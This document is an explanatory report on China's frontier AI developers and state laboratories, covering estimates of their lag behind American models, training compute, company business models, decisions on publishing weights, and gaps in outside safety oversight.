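# China's frontier AI developers and state laboratories: who they are, who governs them, and how far outside oversight reaches

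## China's frontier models and how far they trail American ones

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the highest yet reached. The term is relative, so a model can stop being a frontier model within months as better ones appear. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models itself instead of building products on somebody else's. Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China.

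China has three kinds of frontier developer. The large internet companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent build models alongside their shopping, video, search and gaming businesses. Start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) focus almost entirely on models. The state also funds laboratories, including the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which publish their own research and models. Companies built the Chinese models that came near the top of international rankings in 2026.

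### Weights, experts and training compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token after another. Its predictions depend on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models. An open-weight developer publishes the weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that anyone with enough computing power can then use the model for any purpose, including cyberattacks. The developer may still keep the training data and code private, and some licences restrict use, but nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have copied them. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, according to Epoch AI, a research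 institute that tracks AI models and their capabilities. Stanford HAI notes that even Baidu, which previously kept its models closed, now publishes the weights of some flagships.

Many of these models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small routing component selects a few of the network's many separate blocks, called experts, to process each token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, while the number of active parameters, those used for a given token, determines how much arithmetic that token requires. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B gives both figures, 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones.

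Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some laws use it as a threshold. A common approximation is:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula multiplies by 6 because each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model reads a token and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust that parameter. For 22 billion active parameters and 36 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (22 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²), or about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure Epoch AI lists for Qwen3-235B-A22B. Using the total parameter count instead would give a number more than ten times too high.

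### The lag in months

The broadest yardstick for comparing the two countries is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale. It borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, each model has a capability, and Epoch fits all of these at once so that they reproduce the known scores as closely as possible:

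expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A benchmark's slope describes how sharply it separates models of similar strength. Because every model is on the same scale, two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

On this index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. To measure the lag, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model on each day and counted the time since the leading American model was last no better than it, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released fourteen months earlier.

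A newer calculation by Epoch AI, from May 2026, gives a smaller lag for a slightly different comparison. It found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This approximates the gap between China and the United States only because the leading open models are mostly Chinese and the leading closed ones American. The test was also lenient. Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark data and counted an open model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

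Epoch gives two reasons why even that may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. The closed laboratories also do not always release their best models.

The estimated lag also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters released in July 2026, ranked third worldwide on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), puts its lag at about one and a half months on that index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score that he calculated himself. He attributes the difference to agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index and are where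 Kimi K3 is strongest. In advanced mathematics, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks included no tests of cyber or biological capability, or of work with very long documents.

The gap can look very small when expressed as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% in October 2026, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. That figure comes from a single benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model scored 83.4. Near the top of a 100-point scale, a difference of about two points can represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year.

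The measured gap depends just as much on when it is measured, and is narrowest in the week of a big Chinese release. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had slipped from third place to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released new models. In late November the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Some of the Chinese models' drop came from a change to the index, which had just added tests on which they do worse. The same article forecasts a lag of up to nine months as access to chips and to American models' outputs tightens, but it relies on an Epoch result about cyber capability as if it covered all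 capabilities.

In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier, and that result is reasonably solid. For general capability, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the lag at six and a half months in December, and Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November, put it at six to nine. A little over half a year is the most defensible single figure for the end of 2026. Epoch's four-month estimate from May is out of date and was low even when it was published.

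### The gap in computing power

Chinese developers are much further behind in training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. The largest Chinese training runs with a published estimate used between 1 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The figures below are from Epoch AI, which also grades its confidence in each compute estimate.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI score |
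|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | likely | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | confident | 133.1 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 144.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | likely | 148.2 |

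These "speculative" estimates can rest on guesses. For GLM-4, an older Z.ai model, the developer disclosed ten trillion training tokens but no parameter count. Epoch AI used an outside guess of 200 billion parameters to estimate 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP; a guess of 100 billion would have halved the estimate. Epoch AI also warns that its coverage of Chinese models may be worse than its coverage of others. The estimates predate Kimi K3, which is almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4, so the largest Chinese training run by December 2026 may well be bigger than those estimated.

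Kimi K2.5 scores slightly above Grok 4 with an estimated eighty-sixth of the compute. One reason is that training methods improve, so a model from January 2026 needs less compute than one from July 2025 to get the same result. Another may be distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which Anthropic accuses Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing on an industrial scale. The final training run also uses only a fraction of a developer's compute. Chinese start-ups such as MiniMax and Z.ai use far more on experiments, according to Epoch AI. A competitor that knows how a rival's model works would still need perhaps three months to train its own.

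Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's total AI computing power, while 80,000 Hours estimates about sixteen times. Both gaps are much wider than the lag in capability would suggest, so people who look mainly at chips tend to see a more secure American lead than people who look at test scores.

### Perceptions of a Chinese lead

Public First, however, polled 18,000 people in 15 countries and found that most now see China ahead of the United States in AI capability (Constantin, 2026, *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*). Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, tried to explain such beliefs in the newsletter ChinaTalk in December 2026. She started from the argument of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states allows. Qian asked people in Washington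 how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer.

She thinks the answer depends less on benchmarks than on six supposed Chinese advantages. Talent, electricity and data are inputs to AI development, while commercial success, the use of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy are results of it. She thinks many of these have little to do with progress at the frontier, and that people often overrate them because they mistake a government plan for an achievement or assume a famous case is typical.

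Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, of whom 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, though the famous cases are researchers who returned to China, such as Moonshot's chief executive Yang Zhilin. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries and have less computing power to offer.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry consumes almost two-thirds of it, and Qian adds that China has less per person. The per-person figure is weak evidence, since the amount of power data centres need does not depend on population. She argues more convincingly that electricity is no use for training models without advanced chips and memory.

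Chinese makes up about 1.1% of web content, and platforms such as WeChat block other companies' crawlers, so Chinese and American laboratories train their models on much the same, mostly Western, web data. Frontier progress also depends increasingly on post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model with specialised examples and practice tasks, and raw surveillance data is of little help at that stage. Qian cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together put about 5% of their compute into post-training in early 2024 and projects 55% for the end of 2026.

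The best argument against Qian is that frontier capability is the wrong thing to compare, even if most of this is true. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster proposes defining a lead as the tasks a user can do with one country's models but not with the other's. Someone who needs to run a strong model on their own servers without the developer's permission may find one only in China, and for that user China is ahead. An essay from the Harvard Kennedy School makes a similar point about factories and robots, where success depends on local governments, investors and manufacturers willing to adopt the technology, which a better language model does not supply.

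According to The Decoder, Moonshot, which has roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3 just after SemiAnalysis had said that Chinese laboratories had too little computing power to reach the frontier. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that China can close a gap quickly even if American companies open it again. The months since July support only half of that, because the gap did open again but Chinese developers had not closed it by late November. Some of China's leading researchers are cautious too. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

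Anyone considering an American slowdown needs to know how long China would take to reach the present American level. The usual lag figure instead measures how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are today. scaling01 estimated the forward-looking lag for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, at about eleven months, roughly twice his backward-looking figure. The estimate extends a trend that includes whatever Chinese developers learn from American models. If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would eventually have nothing new to learn from them, and catching up might take longer.

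### Outside Western institutions

With a lag of half a year, capabilities that worry American testers today will probably appear in Chinese models next year, mostly as open weights. The developers of those models will have worked under different obligations from their American counterparts.

OpenAI and Anthropic let government testers examine major models before release, under voluntary agreements with the American body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). No Chinese developer is publicly known to have such an agreement. Both bodies can download and test Chinese open-weight models once they are published, but that is too late for a bad result to delay the release.

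The leading American laboratories also publish safety policies stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they will apply. They wrote these policies themselves and can change them. Chinese companies have rarely published anything comparable, although Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Qwen3-Max was trained with an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 15% of that threshold. A Chinese or American company could therefore offer a model of that size to Californians without having any duties under the law.

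At home, Chinese developers must put a generative AI service through an assessment and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering it to the public. This procedure is known as filing. It is less clear whether Beijing can catch a dangerous model before its weights go online, a question the staff of the newsletter ChinaTalk debated in *Kimi and Xi*, days after Kimi K3 came out.

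## The companies: ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and the start-ups

Developers decide whether to publish a model's weights mainly on business grounds, which depend on what else they sell. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent can fund AI research from their older businesses and rent out computing power, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have little to sell except their models. Some of the strongest Chinese models in 2026 nevertheless came from these smaller companies, and the large companies were often their investors, suppliers and customers as well as their competitors.

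### ByteDance

ByteDance created TikTok and runs Doubao, the most popular chatbot in China. Its research team, Seed, develops the Doubao models, and its cloud business, Volcano Engine, sells other companies access to them (Palat, 2026, *What is Doubao 2.0?*). When version 2.0 came out in February 2026, ByteDance claimed that the model competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at roughly a tenth of the price. The company does not release the weights of its main models.

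Doubao had more than 100 million daily users in February, according to The New Indian Express' *TikTok creator ByteDance goes 'all-in on AI' with chatbot, video generator*. By September of the same year it had passed 200 million, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026), which drew on the Chinese outlet LatePost. Doubao models processed more than 50 trillion tokens a day in February. Google had reported the equivalent of about 43 trillion a day the previous October, so ByteDance was handling text on the same scale as the largest American companies.

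ByteDance is now trying to earn money from office work. On 25 August it launched Doubao Work, an agent (a program that carries out a task in many steps instead of only answering a question). According to company figures reported in *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元* (李, 2026), after three months the product had 8 million daily users and its business customers were paying at a rate of 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) a year. Users can choose between two ByteDance models, Doubao 2.1 Lite and Doubao 2.1 Pro, and since 12 November they can also choose Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. ByteDance has China's biggest chatbot, but it evidently thinks that some paying customers would prefer a start-up's model.

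ByteDance is privately held, so outsiders know only roughly what it spends. The New Indian Express reported that it was Nvidia's largest Chinese customer in 2024 and planned to spend billions of dollars on chips and other AI infrastructure in 2026. It also has the biggest AI team in Chinese technology, and a headhunter told the newspaper that it sometimes pays two or three times the market salary.

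### Alibaba

Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. But Alibaba released its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, through its apps and cloud service on 16 November 2026 without publishing the weights. It promised to publish the weights of smaller Qwen4 models.

Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 71 billion are active, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. Alibaba reported that it scored 75.7 on a set of coding tests, against 75.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and 74.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody had independently checked these scores, and the margins are too small to mean much.

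In September, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced plans for a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, two to four times the size of Qwen3.8-Max, its flagship at the time (The Business Times, *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres*). Alibaba expects to reach that size with its Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 series.

How much computing power such a model would need depends on its active parameters. Suppose that a model of 10 trillion parameters used 3% of them for each token, as Qwen4-Max does, and that Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3-235B-A22B. At six operations per active parameter per token, training would take:

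6 × (300 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about four times Epoch AI's estimate for Qwen3-Max and close to its estimate for GPT-5. Alibaba could well choose a different ratio or more data, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a 10-trillion-parameter model would not necessarily require a larger training run than any in America.

Alibaba has also begun to use its models to do some of its research. In its September announcement, Alibaba (2026) described a month of automated work in which Qwen3.8-Max designed experiments, checked data and diagnosed errors to improve its own training. After 33 rounds, the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index had risen from 40 to 45. That is a large gain for a month if it carries over to ordinary work. Alibaba did not show that it does, and repeated attempts to improve a model can easily improve its performance mainly on the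 tests.

#### Cloud profits and chatbot losses

Alibaba makes money from AI mainly by renting out computing power. In the quarter to September 2026, revenue from its AI cloud and computing business rose 53% to 60.97 billion yuan (about $9.1 billion), according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan of that. The division's adjusted operating margin rose from 10% to 14.5%, as Exame's *A Alibaba descobriu onde a IA dá dinheiro* (2026) reported.

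The division that develops Qwen and runs its apps did much worse. It had an adjusted loss of 10.5 billion yuan, up from 3.4 billion a year earlier, on revenue of 4.4 billion, so it spent about 3.4 yuan for every yuan of revenue. Alibaba attributed the larger loss to more investment in AI and to the cost of running the Qwen app. Every question to a chatbot uses computing power, so a free app loses more money as people use it more.

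Both divisions need data centres. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan on capital equipment in the September quarter and 67.8 billion in the quarter before, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). That half-year total is nearly a third of the 380 billion yuan it had originally planned to spend on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. In the September quarter it spent 34.5 billion yuan more than its operations brought in, and in August it sold new shares worth about $10 billion to pay for more computing power.

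Some of the chips are Alibaba's own. Its chip unit, T-Head, released the Zhenwu M890 in May, and Wu says that systems built from it already run finished models of more than 2 trillion parameters, a task known as inference. A successor, the V900, is due in early 2027. Alibaba says that it will have three times the performance and that up to 500,000 of the chips could work together in a single cluster, for training as well as inference. T-Head has yet to deliver the V900 in quantity, so using it for training remains a plan.

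In September Wu also set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. Two months later he told investors that Alibaba might lower its long-term computing targets because governments were changing their rules on computing power, 饶 reported. Wu expects spending to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028. Alibaba could still develop a model of 10 trillion parameters with less data-centre capacity than it planned, but the model would need the same scarce chips as the cloud customers who pay for it.

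### Baidu

Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and was the first of the country's large internet companies to release a rival to ChatGPT, launching Ernie Bot in March 2023. It no longer leads the field. In November 2026 it unveiled ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, the latest model in the series after ERNIE 5.0. Baidu (2026) reported that the new model ranked second among open-source models on a leaderboard for building websites. This is a good result on one kind of task, but it does not show that Baidu leads China in AI.

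Baidu has long paid for its research with advertising, but its online marketing revenue in the September quarter fell 22% from a year earlier, to 11.9 billion yuan. The company blamed a weak economy, competition and its own decision to put users before short-term income while it rebuilds search around AI. A search engine that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on advertisements. Alibaba and ByteDance can add a chatbot without doing the same damage to their shopping and video businesses.

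Baidu has less to spend than its competitors. Its revenue for the quarter was 30.8 billion yuan, well below what Alibaba spent on capital equipment. Baidu spent 4.8 billion yuan on research and development, 7% less than a year earlier. Research budgets and capital spending are not directly comparable, but a cut in research during an AI race strongly suggests a budget constraint.

Baidu does not seem to lack distribution. Its main app had 604 million monthly users in September, yet revenue from its AI applications did not grow over the year. It also kept its models closed while DeepSeek and Alibaba were winning developers with open ones. wallstreet-online's *KI-Hammer bei Baidu* names Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot as the competitors putting the most pressure on it. Falling advertising income and a late turn to open weights are the most likely reasons for Baidu's decline, though neither explains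 why its AI application revenue was flat.

Baidu's strongest business is now computing power, and it increasingly earns money by running AI models, whether or not it developed them. Revenue from AI cloud infrastructure rose 94% to 8.2 billion yuan, and the part of that revenue from renting out AI chips nearly tripled. Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, showed a new inference chip, the M100, in July and expected to be ready for volume production by the end of 2026. In November Baidu opened Token Exchange, a marketplace where providers of AI models can find customers.

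### Tencent and the start-ups

Tencent, which owns WeChat and the world's largest games business, released its Hunyuan 4 (Hy4) model in November 2026. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, previously worked at OpenAI. Tencent's revenue in the September quarter was 207.3 billion yuan, more than six times Baidu's. Operating profit fell 6%, but would have risen 8% without the new AI products, according to DoNews' *豆包工作上线三个月，DAU 已突破 800万* (2026). Tencent can absorb that cost for a long time. It has also invested in Moonshot, one of its strongest competitors.

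#### Moonshot

Moonshot described Kimi K3, its July model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the largest open-weight model in the world. In the announcement on its Kimi website, it also admitted that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

The design of K3 reflects a shortage of computing power. Its routing component picks 16 of 896 experts (1.8%) for each token. The share of active parameters is higher, because every token also passes through parts of the network that are not divided into experts. K3.1 Pro, which followed in October, has 104 billion active parameters, or 3.7% of the total. Moonshot claims that K3's design and training methods together turn computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as the previous generation. Late in the project, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on kernels, the small programs that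 carry out calculations quickly on a chip.

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by putting K3 through large-scale practice in hundreds of fields, rather than training a new model from scratch, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. In Moonshot's own tests, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. It did far worse on some other tests, including Program Bench, where it scored 31.5 and Opus 5.5 scored 65.

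Agent Arena offers a better check, because Moonshot does not run it. The site records whether people who give a model a real task confirm that it succeeded, complain, or have to correct it. It assigns models at random and estimates how much better or worse each one does than the average. After more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model but only thirteenth overall. It is therefore probably the strongest open-weight model for this sort of work, but the scores that put it level with the best American models overstate its ability.

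Even so, investors have valued Moonshot highly. In June it was seeking money at a valuation of about $30 billion, according to Dawn's *China's Moonshot unveils world's 'largest' open AI model, Kimi K3*. By October it had completed a round at about $50 billion and was aiming to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

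#### DeepSeek, Z.ai and others

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs the hedge fund High-Flyer. The fund's profits paid for the early research, so DeepSeek did not need backing from an internet company. It trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, was one of the two largest Chinese models until Kimi K3 appeared. The smaller V4.1 Flash is still competitive on some tests. In Moonshot's comparison, it scored highest of any model on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the American models.

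Z.ai trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Its GLM-5.2 model surprised many Western analysts by scoring close to the top closed American models, and the company published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Z.ai also sells its models through Amazon Web Services, so American companies can buy them from a supplier they already use. MiniMax, also listed in Hong Kong, was developing a model with 2.7 trillion parameters in July, and Meituan, best known for food delivery, had trained one with 1.6 trillion.

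The table compares the main companies at the end of 2026. A dash means that there is no reliable figure.

| Company | Leading or latest model | Total parameters | Weights | Main sources of revenue | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Doubao 2.1 Pro | – | Closed | Video apps, advertising | Nvidia |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | Closed; smaller models promised as open | Online shopping, cloud | Own T-Head chips for inference, among others |
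| Baidu | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | – | Open | Search advertising, cloud | Own Kunlunxin chips, among others |
| Tencent | Hy4 | – | – | Games, social media, advertising | – |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, V4.1 Flash | 1.6 trillion (V4-Pro) | Open | Access to models | Nvidia H800 for V3 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Open, with licence conditions | Access to models, subscriptions | Nvidia H200 and an unnamed alternative in published tests |
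| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | – | Open | Access to models | – |

### Why smaller companies can lead

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-scoring Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index in late November. Alibaba says its Qwen4-Max is better, at least at coding. Even if Alibaba is right, Moonshot, a company of a few hundred people, is roughly level with one that spends billions of dollars a quarter on equipment.

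The large companies use much of their computing power to serve their users. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for every token, so the daily total is:

compute per day (FLOP) ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per day

ByteDance was processing about 50 trillion tokens a day in February. If its models had 20 billion active parameters on average, which is only a guess, this would have taken 2 × (20 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10¹²), or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, every day. ByteDance would then have used about as much computing power in three days of serving customers as Moonshot used for the final training run of Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI puts at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

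ByteDance could not turn all of that over to research. It needs the users, and some chips that can run finished models are too weak or too poorly connected for training. DeepSeek also has a large audience to serve, with 81.6 million weekly users early in the year, about half of Doubao's 155 million. Still, a developer without a huge free app can give a larger share of its best chips to training and experiments.

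The start-ups also have more resources than their size suggests, because large companies invest in them and rent them computers. Alibaba and Tencent both invested in Moonshot. Alibaba says that part of the growth in its cloud business comes from AI laboratories that rent computers to train and run their models. It can therefore earn money from a successful competitor through both cloud fees and its shares in the company.

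This arrangement gives the start-ups access to far more equipment than they could buy, but it makes them dependent on competitors. Wu has said that demand for AI computing far exceeds what Alibaba can supply. When chips are short, a cloud company has to choose between running its own models and its customers', and a start-up that rents from a competitor has little protection if the company puts its own first. DeepSeek, backed by a hedge fund, had more independence at the start. A public listing offers Z.ai and MiniMax another source of money, though a volatile one. By midday on the day Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, shares in Z.ai had fallen 21.9% and those in MiniMax 13.8%.

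### Why companies publish weights

Publishing the weights of a model that was expensive to train makes more sense for a company that lacks the chips to serve everyone who wants to use it. Cloud companies around the world can then run the model on their own chips. The developer loses some sales but reaches users it could not have served itself.

For the largest models, these users are mostly organisations with their own data centres. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, each taking up two bytes at full precision, so the weights alone fill about 5.6 terabytes. Compressing each parameter to half a byte cuts this to 1.4 terabytes, which still fills the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips, and processing text requires more. Hardly anyone can run such a model at home, so most people who use the open weights will rent access to them from a cloud company.

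Moonshot's licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro for free, but a company that offers it to others as a service and earns more than $20 million a year must make a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. ByteDance would need a separate agreement to offer the model as a service from its own servers.

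Moonshot also sells access to its new models before it publishes their weights. The interval was about twelve days for K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot planned a similar one for K3. Until the weights are out, anyone who wants the newest Kimi model has to buy it from Moonshot. The advantage then shrinks, because other hosts can run the same model and compete on price. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens for K3.1 Pro and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than for K3. It also sells a faster version at twice the price, which gives customers a reason to stay when other hosts offer the model.

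Open weights also bring in business in less direct ways. Developers who build a product on a model tend to come back for its successor, and Chinese companies publish weights partly for this reason, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Foreign companies that would not send confidential documents to a server in China can run the model on their own machines. A strong open release also attracts investors. Moonshot's valuation rose by about two-thirds in the months around the launch of K3, but the whole market for AI companies was booming, so the release does not explain all of the increase.

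Alibaba gains cloud customers instead, since someone who adopts a free Qwen model may then pay Alibaba for the computers to run it. ByteDance also has a cloud business, but more than 200 million people open Doubao every day, so it has much less need for publicity or outside hosts. It can still offer its cloud customers the models that others publish, which makes it one of the clearest beneficiaries of open weights among the companies that mostly do not release their own.

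### Why some now hold them back

Alibaba decided to keep Qwen4-Max closed a month after the Chinese government proposed limits on exporting the technology behind very large models. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, present the decision as part of a wider retreat by Chinese developers, several of which had also reduced their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The decision is consistent with Alibaba responding to the proposal, because Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, the draft's limits start at 2 trillion, and Alibaba still intends to publish the smaller versions.

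The timing is less convincing. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, after the proposal, even though that model is larger than Alibaba's. The proposal also promises easier treatment for open-source technology. Alibaba had already kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, long before the proposal and more than a year before it released Qwen4-Max. The proposal may have made an open release look riskier, but Alibaba already had good commercial reasons to keep its best model closed.

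One advantage of keeping Qwen4-Max's weights closed is that Alibaba can sell the model itself. If it published them, Baidu, Tencent and foreign cloud companies could offer the same model and take a share of the income from training that Alibaba had paid for. Closed weights also let Alibaba set a low price to win customers without having to match every other host. Its Singapore service charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, according to Exame's *Alibaba lança Qwen4-Max, nova IA que interpreta imagens e vídeos* (2026). The output price is less than half of Moonshot's.

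The smaller open models can keep attracting developers, who may later pay for the flagship. This division works for Alibaba because it has enough chips to serve paying customers and a cloud service to reach them. Moonshot would find it harder to copy, because closing its best model would give up its advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would still need more chips to serve the customers it kept.

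A stock market listing could make Moonshot reconsider releasing open weights, since shareholders may ask why other companies are allowed to sell its main product. Z.ai is already listed and still published the weights of GLM-5.3. Open weights remain the cheapest way for a company short of chips to find users, so more computing power would probably do more to end the practice than pressure from investors.

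## State research laboratories and links to the military

China's state laboratories also publish model weights, but they do not depend on model sales for income. Governments fund much of their work and expect it to help other scientists and local industry. The laboratories trained some of China's first very large models, years before DeepSeek was widely known abroad. By 2026 the companies had overtaken them, and several of the laboratories' newest models were adapted from company models.

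The Chinese military awards contracts directly to research institutes with old defence ties. Private contractors also build military systems for it around DeepSeek's published models, which they can do without DeepSeek's help.

### How a state laboratory works

Most of these laboratories have a city or province as their main backer. China chose regional AI laboratories that rich city governments could pay for instead of setting up a few national ones, according to The Diplomat (2023). The Ministry of Science and Technology often joins as a founder, and local universities supply many of the researchers. Since 2020, Beijing and several provinces have promoted general AI, meaning systems that could do most of the intellectual work people do, according to the Jamestown Foundation (2025), a research institute in Washington.

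| Laboratory | Founded | Main public backers | Best known for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2020 | Shanghai city government | Intern models, safety research |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | 2018 | Beijing city government, science ministry | Wu Dao models |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | 2018 | Shenzhen and Guangdong governments | Large computing clusters |
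| Institute of Automation, Beijing | 1956 | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Computer vision, Zidong Taichu models |
| Zhejiang Lab, Hangzhou | 2017 | Zhejiang provincial government | Computing for science |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) | 2020 | Beijing city government, science ministry | Agents that learn in simulated surroundings |

MERICS, a China research institute in Berlin, describes Shanghai AI Laboratory as a "New R&D Institute" in its *Profile* of the laboratory. The science ministry's 2019 guidelines allow such institutes to register as non-profit organisations, public institutions or companies. They can also raise money from several sources and set their own pay. Older state institutes have fixed posts and salary scales, which makes it harder for them to compete with ByteDance for researchers.

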